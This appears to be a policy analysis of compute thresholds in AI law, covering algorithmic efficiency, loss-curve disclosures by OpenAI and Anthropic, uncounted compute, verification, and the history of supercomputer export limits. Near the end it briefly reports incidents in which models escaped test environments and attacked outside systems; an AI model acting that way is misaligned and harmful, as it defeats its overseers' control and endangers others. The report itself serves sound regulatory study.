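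Multiplying the two factors gives about 44 times over six years, or a little under 1.9 times a year. That is well below the usual estimates, which fits the idea that small developers gain less than those estimates suggest. It doesn't fully confirm the idea, because the experiment also left out post-training and everything that companies keep secret.

The experiment's small scale is the main reason for caution. A run of 10^19 operations is one ten-millionth of the 10^26 threshold. Careful data selection helps small models a lot because they have little room for useless material, while large models can absorb a good deal of it. Patel and Han also think the experiment understates the value of work on models, much of which made very large training runs possible. Without that work, a run across many thousands of chips might have become unstable or run out of memory.

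Patel and Han's results and those of Gundlach and colleagues have opposing implications for small developers. If most of the efficiency gain comes from designs that only help at large scale, a small group with old chips gets little of it. If most of it comes from better data, and better data helps small models most, a small group can get much of the gain by downloading the data. The text Patel and Han used was free. Gundlach and colleagues did not test data themselves, so the two studies can both be right, and a forecast based only on model designs would miss the part of the gain that is easiest to share.

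### The acceleration in pretraining loss

All these estimates rest mainly on models released before 2026. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published newer evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the company's measurements of log-perplexity (another name for pretraining loss) for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, analysed the figures two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by Cotra and Denain with Tom Cunningham (2026), fitted two straight lines to them. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast.

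The data can't show that algorithmic efficiency is now improving seven times faster, because the chart plots loss against release date rather than training compute. A developer can lower loss by finding better methods or by using the old methods with more chips. If OpenAI published the compute behind each of the 13 points, outsiders could begin to separate the two effects.

The forum post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an ordinary explanation. According to gw, it was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If the company fixed its problems, applied its saved-up research and then used the computing power it had accumulated, loss would drop sharply even if the underlying pace of discovery had not changed. gw treats this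 as the default explanation without insisting that it is true.

The data fits that story fairly well. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. This flat stretch makes the first line unusually shallow, so the ratio of seven compares a recovery with a slump. A longer run of data from other companies would help. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December, and it also falls over time.

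The measurement is also in doubt. OpenAI tested its models on text from its own codebase and says it held back only a small amount for testing. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company also changed how its models divide text into tokens, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for this. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible.

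Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability measures, the ECI and the MCI, stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss did not. In a 5 December note, METR's researchers suggested as a possible explanation that models may differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. They presented this as a hypothesis, in a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its usual research.

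Capability can also rise while pretraining loss stays the same. In late November, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* examined models whose parameters anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, newer ones scored higher on the ECI, and the score rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open models overall. The contrast is starker at OpenAI, whose models improved greatly in mathematics, programming and many other areas between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while their pretraining loss hardly changed.

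## What a count of training compute leaves out

Two models with the same official training compute can differ widely in capability. Sometimes one was trained on better text, as in Patel and Han's experiment. Lawmakers can respond to that kind of progress by lowering the threshold now and then.

A harder problem is that some compute makes a model more capable but isn't counted toward the legal total, and some is counted the same as compute that adds much less capability. Epoch AI doubts that lowering the threshold would fix this, because researchers don't know how much capability each newer training method adds or how the methods interact.

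### Compute spent on other models

In the usual form of distillation, a student model learns from the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information than the teacher's final answer. Making the student takes compute to train the teacher, run it to produce those probabilities, and train the student itself. According to Epoch AI, current policies typically count only the student's own training. That is why DistilBERT seemed to need only 3% of its teacher's compute. Meta used distillation on a much larger scale to make the small and medium versions of Llama 4 from a bigger model, Behemoth.

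Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 operations and a student model with 8 × 10^24. The student depends on more than 2 × 10^26 operations, but its own training run is below both the American and the European thresholds. California's law still applies to the company because it trained the teacher, but the law may not apply to a competitor that trains a student on answers collected from the teacher's public service.

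Synthetic data raises a similar problem, and the legal definitions differ on it. Microsoft built its phi-4 model largely on text written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and generating that text took about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training compute budget. (Epoch AI calls this an extreme case.) If a developer uses 1.2 × 10^25 operations in total and a quarter of them generate data, training takes 9 × 10^24. The EU counts both, so the model crosses the 10^25 threshold. President Biden's 2023 order did not count data generation, and California's definition does not mention it.

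The EU exempts publicly accessible data from the count, so once a company has published a large synthetic dataset, every later developer can train on it without counting the operations that produced it. Developers also use models to generate whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and scoring rules, as the makers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 did. Epoch AI thinks the current counting rules capture this poorly.

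Reward models are a third case. These are separate models that developers often train to judge which of a model's attempts were good during reinforcement learning, and training them may involve generating millions of answers. OpenAI's researchers partly credited their reward models and a "universal verifier" for a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Epoch AI says regulatory counts miss this compute entirely, but it gives no figure for the amount.

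### Some operations add more than others

The laws in force do count post-training, but they treat every operation as equal, even though some can improve a model far more than others. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that this training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably built on. The high-effort version of o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. On the hardest problems in a standard mathematics test, it scored 95%, compared with 50% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI thinks that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

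OpenAI has not confirmed which model o1 started from, and some of the gain comes from longer reasoning when the model runs. The starting point is clearer for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. If one developer spent 6 × 10^24 operations on pre-training, and another spent 5 × 10^24 on pre-training and 10^24 on reinforcement learning, both could report the same total, but only the second would have a model that was good at competition mathematics.

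Kaplan's article of December 2026 has newer evidence. Its scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the best pre-training of the four but scored below both reasoning models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. Kaplan was arguing against a limit based on loss, and the figures don't show how much compute the later stages took. But the Sonnet models' near-identical losses suggest that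 most of their improvement came after pre-training.

According to Epoch AI, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. If reasoning training starts at 10% of pre-training compute, one tenfold increase makes it as large as the original pre-training. Growth that fast has to slow once reasoning training takes up most of a company's chips. By then, a total of 10^26 operations covers a very different mix of work from the one legislators had in mind in 2023, when nearly all of it was pre-training.

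### Compute spent while the model runs

A finished model can also do more if its user runs it for longer. The model can use the extra compute for one long attempt, in which it checks and corrects its work, or for several separate attempts, only one of which has to succeed.

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how agents' performance changes when they may use more tokens per task. Agents are models that carry out tasks in many steps using software tools. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports each model's "time horizon", the length of task it has an 80% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On narrow cybersecurity tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lifted the leading models' time horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours.

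About 8% of the cybersecurity tasks were solved only by agents allowed at least 10 million tokens. No model with a limit below 30 million tokens completed "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software tasks by about 25%, and a limit of up to 5 million improved results on maths and academic questions by about 22%.

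More compute did not always help. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual limit. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an attack. Such checks are easy in cybersecurity, so the HealthBench result offers little reassurance about that field.

No compute threshold covers any of this. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU's AI Act, Biden's revoked order and Britain's voluntary approach, and found all three silent on inference. Adding inference to the total would not help much either. Running a model takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion active parameters uses about

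2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^7 = 10^19

operations to process 50 million tokens. (The true figure is somewhat higher, because long texts take extra work.) That is one ten-millionth of 10^26. The extra inference that took AISI's leading models from 2 hours to 14 would vanish in the rounding of a training total.

Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the developer makes up the difference with inference. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and AISI's results give some reason to doubt that inference can replace so much training. Newer models gained more from large token limits than older ones did, so extra inference seems to help strong models more than weak ones.

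A model can become more capable after its developer finishes counting training compute, which weakens a threshold based on that count. As the price per token falls, more people can afford to use 50 million tokens on a task, so the model becomes more useful to an attacker with no change in its training compute. Better tools have a similar effect. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's Claude a much stronger programmer by connecting it to outside software and data.

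Inference also affects the tests that are supposed to follow a compute filter. An evaluator who stopped at 2.5 million tokens would have recorded a time horizon of 2 hours for models that could reach 14 hours with a higher token limit. They would also have underestimated the pace of change, since the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

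On 4 December 2026, Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss curve in reply to a proposal by OpenAI's Pachocki that companies pace themselves partly by loss. The same day, Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people often overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's models, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them considerably fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports McCandlish's clarification that the count includes post-training, so Anthropic did not get below 10^26 by leaving out reinforcement learning.

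According to 机器之心, Kaplan says that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that total training compute is therefore a much poorer guide to a model's abilities than pretraining loss. Kaplan expects AI to keep making researchers more productive. If so, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on one model, even if it did nothing to slow its research.

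Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a great deal of it. Anthropic's spending fits this view. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts it at nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, so one quarter's spending would pay for about 70 such runs. Much of the money must go on serving customers, but a company can need enormous computing power without any single model crossing the threshold.

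Anthropic's disclosure gave no figures for individual models, and "fewer than 10^26" could mean 9 × 10^25 or 9 × 10^24, which fall on either side of Europe's threshold of 10^25. "Most" also leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who estimates training compute from public information, pointed out in reply to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more than 10^26. Opus 5.5 may have as well.

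The statement also covers only released models. Kaplan's charts include three that Anthropic had kept internal. The newest, from November, scored 186.3 on the capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the strongest released model. The compute used to train it is not public. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's totals include the compute used to generate synthetic data or train any teacher models. If they don't, they may understate the compute that some of the models required.

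### Who can check the number

An IAEA inspector can weigh a can of plutonium and send a sample to a laboratory. The result does not depend on the operator's records, and another inspector can repeat the measurement years later because the plutonium is still there. A training run leaves nothing comparable to measure. Someone who has the finished model can count its parameters but cannot tell from them how many tokens the developer trained it on, and the standard formula for training compute uses both numbers.

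Outsiders therefore have to estimate training compute, and Nesov's revisions after the disclosure show how rough those estimates can be. Nesov had put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations, partly by working backwards from likely profit margins on running them. The new guess assumes half as many chips and a number format that runs about half as fast, which together reduce the estimate to about a quarter, even though nobody had tried to mislead anyone. By comparison, measurement error at a large reprocessing plant is around 1%, though that can still hide several significant quantities of plutonium.

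Data centre records are better evidence, and they are best at clearing small developers. An H100 chip at its full rated speed performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a customer who has used fewer than 28 million chip-hours in total cannot have reached 10^26. (With a number format that runs twice as fast, the limit is 14 million.)

For a large developer, the same records show very little. At $2 an hour, Anthropic's quarterly spending would buy up to 5 billion chip-hours, enough for more than 10^28 operations at full speed. The company could clearly have trained a model above the threshold, but a cloud company's invoices don't show how it divided those hours between training, failed experiments, synthetic data and answering customers. A developer can also split its work between several cloud companies or use its own data centers.

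Ansari describes a proposal by Heim and others that cloud companies act as record-keepers and verifiers for regulators. This is easier for training, where a few identifiable customers book many chips for long periods, than for inference, where millions of small requests arrive, many from software.

Auditors could settle most of these questions using the developer's internal logs, which can show which job ran on which chips. Epoch AI lists as one advantage of training compute that auditors can check it afterwards, but they need access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. The evaluators would monitor several measures, including how Anthropic allocates its compute.

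The public might see only part of this. METR's earlier *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The IAEA also keeps much of what it learns confidential, but its inspectors take their own measurements and compare them with the operator's accounts. An embedded evaluator could do something similar by comparing a developer's logs with its cloud suppliers' records of chip-hours, but a regulator who has only the developer's declaration cannot.

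### Whether a first filter can afford these gaps

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this, because a first filter can acceptably miss some models if other rules catch them. Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to keep appearing among the models trained with the most compute. Ansari also considers thresholds useful for screening but not enough on their own.

Anthropic's disclosure is a hard test for the 10^26 threshold because most of the models this leading company released in a year fell below it, including some that advanced the frontier. California has no second rule that covers them, which leaves them to the company's own practice. Kaplan's article, for example, included results from automated audits of misaligned behaviour in four recent Claude models. A less careful company could skip such audits for a model below 10^26 without breaking California's law.

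The EU's version works better. Many of the models below 10^26 may still be above the EU's threshold of 10^25, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. But developers do not have to notify the Commission when a smaller model turns out to be surprisingly capable.

The disclosure does not prove that the American threshold misses dangerous models. If Mythos and Fable took more than 10^26 operations, the threshold still covered the strongest models on the market. Nesov calculates that if the first version of Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods save a factor of three, matching it would take about 10^26. On those assumptions, the threshold is about right for models of that strength today. If the compute required falls tenfold each year, the threshold would be ten times too high by the end of 2027.

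A regulator in California could not have discovered any of this from the filings the law requires, because it requires none for a model below 10^26. The public learned how many frontier models were below the threshold because Anthropic, which has been asking for a lower threshold since June, chose to disclose the number.

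## Computer export controls as an earlier threshold that had to move

The United States used a numerical threshold to control computer exports long before anyone proposed one for AI training compute. In 1991 it agreed with Japan, the other main supplier of supercomputers, to require special safeguards on exports of any computer rated at 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) or more. By January 2002 the American limit for sales to countries such as China, India and Russia was 190,000 MTOPS, almost a thousand times higher.

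MTOPS measures speed, whereas training compute is a total number of operations. A computer running at the 2002 limit would need almost 17 million years to perform 10^26 operations. Officials calculated a computer's MTOPS rating from its hardware, regardless of the software it ran, based mainly on how fast its processors could carry out each kind of operation and the length of the numbers they worked with.

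### Seven increases in eight years

The 1991 limit replaced a list of named machines. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study that the US government helped to fund, reports that from 1984 American and Japanese officials jointly controlled the ten or so fastest machines by name. In 1988 the Commerce Department proposed a numerical definition of a supercomputer based on the peak speed of the Cray-1, a machine from the 1970s. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) already described fixed supercomputer thresholds as obsolete and suggested indexing them.

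| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Technology had outrun the list of named machines, and manufacturers wanted a published rule |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | To promote American exports |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | The Stanford study found that controls below about 7,000 would soon stop working |
| July 1999 and February 2000 | 12,500 and 20,000 after the second increase | Rapid technological change |
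| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Rapid technological change |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Better technology, mass-market sales and foreign availability |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would soon be on wide sale |

The first two figures mark the point at which a computer counted as a supercomputer and needed special safeguards. The later figures are the levels above which a sale to a sensitive country, such as China or Russia, needed a licence. A few countries, including Iran and North Korea, faced a near-total ban throughout.

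The government did not base any of the increases on a finding that the computers had become less useful for weapons. The Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) describes the principle as setting the limit just above what a risky buyer could get elsewhere. Defense Department officials told Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), that the market and the administration's view of what it could control had determined the 190,000 figure (*Export Controls*, 2002). Computers at or below that level met 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs.

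GAO also found that the 2002 increase had come too early. The president's report to Congress named ten companies that would supply the new servers, but by May 2002 only Unisys was making one. The old limit was not much of a burden on exporters either. In 2001 they applied for 16 licences at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and the government approved all but one. The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinates such controls, still had a limit of 28,000.

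By 2000, government and industry experts were telling GAO that MTOPS, the unit used for the thresholds, was out of date because it handled new processor designs badly and did not account for linking computers together. In 2006 the government replaced it with adjusted peak performance, which counts floating-point operations on long numbers and gives more weight to the vector processors used in specialised supercomputers.

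### A lower bound and an upper bound

Goodman and colleagues wanted to replace bargaining between industry and government with a method that anyone could repeat. They argued that controls made sense only if some important military uses required powerful computers, some hostile countries were capable of pursuing those uses, and governments could keep such computers from those countries.

They derived a range for the limit from these premises. The lower bound is the performance of the best computer that governments can no longer keep from a determined buyer, so a limit below it is unenforceable. The upper bound is the lowest performance that the military uses of concern require, so a limit above it lets through the machines it was meant to stop.

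Goodman and colleagues estimated the lower bound from how hard machines were to track. Small, cheap machines sold through dealers were the hardest, especially if the owner could upgrade them. In 1994 Silicon Graphics sold a two-processor PowerChallenge for $128,000 and the full 18-processor version for $1.2 million. A buyer could import the small one legally and add processors later without telling the company. Manufacturers' estimates of how many machines they could practically track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. Goodman and colleagues assumed that a popular model became uncontrollable two years after it went on sale, though they admitted that one year might be more accurate for some models.

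For the upper bound, they asked engineers to name the least powerful computer that could do the job. Engineers rarely think about this because they nearly always want a faster computer. Lockheed had designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on an IBM mainframe rated at 189 MTOPS, but its senior computing staff thought that a machine rated at 0.8 MTOPS would have been just enough. A limit based on the computer Lockheed used would have been more than 200 times too high.

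The best-known justification for the controls did badly under this test. In 1991 the White House had stressed the danger that supercomputers would help countries develop nuclear weapons and missiles. Goodman and colleagues pointed out that the designers of the first nuclear weapons had used mechanical calculators, and that a personal computer was more than enough to repeat their work. More advanced designs needed at least 1,500 MTOPS, a level already too low to control, and data from nuclear tests, which no computer could replace.

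Other military uses required more. One group began at about 7,000 MTOPS, another at 10,000, and some work on underwater sensors needed at least 20,000. Comparing these figures with the study's forecasts of the lower bound shows how the range was expected to move.

| Year | Lower bound (MTOPS) | Next main group of military uses above it |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 | About 7,000 |
| 1996 | 4,800 | About 7,000 |
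| 1997 | 7,600 | About 10,000 |
| Before 2000 | Over 16,000 | About 20,000 |

In 1995 the government could have enforced a limit of 5,000 MTOPS, which would have protected the uses that began at 7,000. By 1997 the lower bound would have passed most of those uses, and no limit could have protected them. The government could still have defended a limit between 7,600 and 10,000 to protect the next group of uses. Control of a particular use fails when the lower bound passes the performance that use requires, but the controls as a whole fail only when no important uses remain above the lower bound.

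Goodman and Wolcott returned to the question in 1998 with Patrick Homer, in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. They concluded that the controls were still viable but much weaker. Many military uses needed powerful computers, but it had become hard to find one that was vital, that a hostile country was likely to pursue effectively, and that depended on machines governments could still control.

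The framework is sound, but its inputs were weak. In 1998 GAO's *Export Controls* criticised the first study for lacking evidence that the computers were really uncontrollable, and for not assessing how countries of concern might use them. The Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department office that ran the controls, replied in effect that the study had been right, because computers faster than 2,000 MTOPS were widely available by 1997 as predicted. But the study had forecast about 7,500 MTOPS for that period, so 2,000 was a much easier test. The upper bound had even weaker support. GAO found that, except for nuclear weapons, the government had not worked out what performance particular countries would need for particular military purposes.

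### Forecasting the weather for a military operation

In 1995, for example, a workstation rated at about 200 MTOPS could run a typical global weather model, which divides the atmosphere into cells 120 km across. Military planners wanted 45 km cells over a smaller region, which took more than 10,000 MTOPS. The American armed services used Cray C90 computers rated at 10,625 MTOPS and considered them barely adequate.

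Goodman and colleagues expected the most powerful uncontrollable machine to reach 7,600 MTOPS in 1997 and more than 16,000 before 2000. If growth was steady between those dates, the most powerful such machine would have passed 10,000 MTOPS, the level needed for the forecasts, in about 1998.

A buyer could also link many ordinary computers into a cluster. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a committee advising the Commerce Department reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. That was seven times what the forecasts required. At the time, the American limit for a single computer sold to China was still 7,000 MTOPS for a civilian buyer and 2,000 for a military one.

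A cluster's rating overstates its performance, though, because its computers have to wait for data from one another. Goodman and colleagues describe a test in which researchers ran a weather model on up to 16 IBM workstations, each rated at about 40 MTOPS. The 16 workstations had a combined rating of 640 MTOPS but took four times as long as a single-processor Cray rated at 500, so they performed like a 125-MTOPS machine, at about a fifth of that rating.

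If the 1999 clusters had wasted the same share of their rated performance, a 70,000-MTOPS cluster would have delivered about 14,000 MTOPS, still enough for the 45-km forecasts. But the weather model had gained little from workstations beyond the eighth, so a much larger cluster might have wasted far more. Clusters of ordinary machines had certainly reached the required rating by 1999, but it is less clear whether they could deliver a useful forecast in time.

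This is why Goodman and colleagues did not base the lower bound on clusters, and officials were still arguing about clusters in 2002. The State Department thought clustering had made high-performance computers impossible to control effectively. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 had concluded that a cluster could not match a single powerful machine. GAO had called the controls ineffective in 2000 because of clustering, yet two years later it objected that a higher limit would save countries from having to build clusters. Both criticisms are fair, because a control that cannot stop a determined buyer may still leave that buyer with a slower and less reliable system. Specialists at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build.

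For some uses this disadvantage hardly mattered. Codebreakers who try every possible key can give each computer its own share of the keys, so the machines barely need to communicate. In 1995, Goodman and colleagues therefore ruled out codebreaking as a reason for controls, although it had been one of the two traditional justifications.

### How far the case resembles training compute

Officials set both the early supercomputer definitions and the AI thresholds by picking a number near the most powerful machines or models of the day. As technology improved, ordinary products soon exceeded both. In 1993 an employee of Silicon Graphics publicly asked President Clinton to raise the supercomputer limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it.

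Each increase also left the government with less information about computer exports. American officials issued 395 computer export licences in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997, after the 1996 increase, and exporters took over much of the checking of buyers. A higher AI threshold would likewise leave more models to their developers' own judgement.

A threshold on total operations is harder to get around than one on speed. One Navy sensor project ran its calculations overnight on a supercomputer rated at a few thousand MTOPS. A cluster of workstations could have done similar work, less accurately, in up to two weeks. The Navy considered that unacceptable, but a patient foreign programme might not have. A developer who trains a model slowly on fewer chips still uses the same number of operations, so slowing down alone doesn't bring the model below a threshold of 10^26 operations.

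The lower bound also matters less for a reporting law such as California's, which relies on companies willing to obey it, than for an export control, which has to work against buyers who want to evade it. The framework applies fully to AI only where a government is trying to stop someone who will not cooperate.

The largest difference is in how the upper bound moves. The MTOPS limits rose because fast hardware spread, while the performance needed for a given task fell more slowly. Goodman and colleagues expected that required performance to fall as algorithms improved. In their example from the Gulf War, engineers changed only the software of an American military communications network that had been inadequate in late 1990, and it was working efficiently by the ground attack of February 1991. But they thought military uses and methods changed more slowly than computers, so officials might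 not need to review the upper bound as often as the lower one.

That advice would be wrong for AI. If the performance needed for the 45-km forecasts had halved every year from 1995, it would have been 5,000 MTOPS in 1996, just above the lower bound of 4,800, and 2,500 in 1997, far below the lower bound of 7,600. Control would have failed in 1996, about two years earlier than with a fixed requirement. If the requirement had fallen tenfold a year, a reasonable planning rate for AI, control would have failed within months.

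When the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls, it also changes what a government can achieve by adjusting its threshold. When hardware spread, the United States could raise its export limit, stop restricting the uses that ordinary machines could now handle, and keep restricting the more demanding ones. Raising a training threshold in the same way would relieve companies whose large models had become commonplace, but it would miss a dangerous model that someone trained with less compute by using better methods. The legislature would have to lower the threshold to cover that model, while the spread of chips gave companies a reason to ask for a higher one.

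## Proposals to lower, raise or replace the compute threshold

Training runs keep growing, so a fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. The models below it also become more capable, because developers keep getting more capability from each operation. An agency with too many models to examine will want a higher threshold, and one worried about the models below it will want a lower one, though the same agency may well have both problems.

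### How many models the thresholds will cover

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. Epoch AI had counted 33 above 10^25 by June 2025. Kumar and Manning also expect more models to cross each threshold every year than the year before.

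Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) makes a similar projection for 10^26. Epoch first estimated the compute of each future year's largest training run from investment, chip prices and run length. It then assumed that other models' training compute would be distributed below that of the largest run roughly as it has been since 2010, and counted how many models would exceed the threshold.

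| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

These figures cover only "notable" models, such as highly cited or widely used ones. Epoch also counts a base model and its later versions as one entry, as it does with DeepSeek's V3 and R1. A law that treats each major modification as a new model would cover more models.

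The median could also be too high. It is based on the assumption that the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, but Anthropic's December disclosure suggests that at least one leading company has relied less on ever larger runs.

Epoch concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. But better methods are a reason to lower thresholds, because they produce equally capable models with less compute. The EU's threshold was just below the compute used for GPT-4 in 2023. It would have had to grow 4.6-fold a year, to about 10^27 in 2026, to keep covering only the largest models. To keep covering every model as capable as GPT-4, it would have had to fall over the same period to about 4 × 10^23 if methods improved threefold a year, or 10^22 if they improved tenfold. After three years, the first threshold would be thousands of times higher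 than the second, and perhaps 100,000 times higher.

The lower figures are hardly practical. In May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23, and few governments would now want to supervise every model as good as GPT-4. A government that lowers its threshold therefore needs to decide which capability it is worried about, a decision legislators avoided when they picked a number near the largest models of the day.

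### Who can change the numbers

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law. Article 51 of the AI Act requires it to amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as improvements in algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers the legislature has given it. Either the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

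California's procedure is slower. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to assess the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and to recommend any updates to the legislature, which alone can adopt them. As it stood in July 2025, the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by rulemaking, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

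Under SB 53, the department should also prefer simple definitions that outsiders can verify and that let developers know before training whether the law will apply to them. It must consider international standards and the views of interested groups, and follow any federal definition as far as that fits the law's purposes. A federal threshold of 10^25 would therefore make the department more likely to recommend the same number for California.

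The department's task is to keep the definition of a frontier model aimed at models "at the frontier" of AI development, and none of these criteria covers how much compute a dangerous model needs. This task would normally favour a higher threshold, since the largest training runs keep growing. In 2026, however, the department has a reason to recommend a lower one, because some models that advanced the frontier took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

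A threshold that keeps up with the frontier still leaves out older models that are dangerous. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that this may require another law.

An ordinary California law takes effect in the January after it passes, so a recommendation the department made in January 2027 would usually become binding in January 2028. If required compute falls tenfold in that year, a threshold that was right when the department recommended it will be ten times too high when it takes effect. The department could allow for the delay by recommending a figure for the date when the law will take effect. The legislature could also write a yearly reduction into the law, much as an appendix to the National Academies' 1991 report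 suggested indexing the supercomputer thresholds. A threshold of 10^25 in 2028 that fell threefold a year would be about 10^24 by 2030.

Neither the EU nor California has moved its main threshold. The AI Act's threshold is still 10^25 after the amendments of July 2026. New York and Illinois copied California's threshold of 10^26.

### California's recommendations of November 2026

California may change its law before the annual review has much effect. On 18 November 2026, the state released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered in September. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that they call for baseline safety standards and independent oversight for all AI developers, with independent testing during training and before release. Under the recommendations, the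 state could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their successors without human input. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

If "all AI developers" is read literally, the state would need a much lower threshold for the baseline standards, or no threshold at all. The phrase would then include a university group that trains a small model for a thesis, so the legislature would probably have to set some cutoff.

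The recommendations followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments and attacked outside systems. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to report an incident involving a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, whatever the model did. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks to improve later policies. It lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. If the threshold leaves out most of the models that a leading company releases, the state will collect much less of this evidence.

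### The dispute over 10^25

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed that federal rules cover large developers' models starting at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. By October, a draft bill with that figure was circulating in Congress. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that parts of the bill could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

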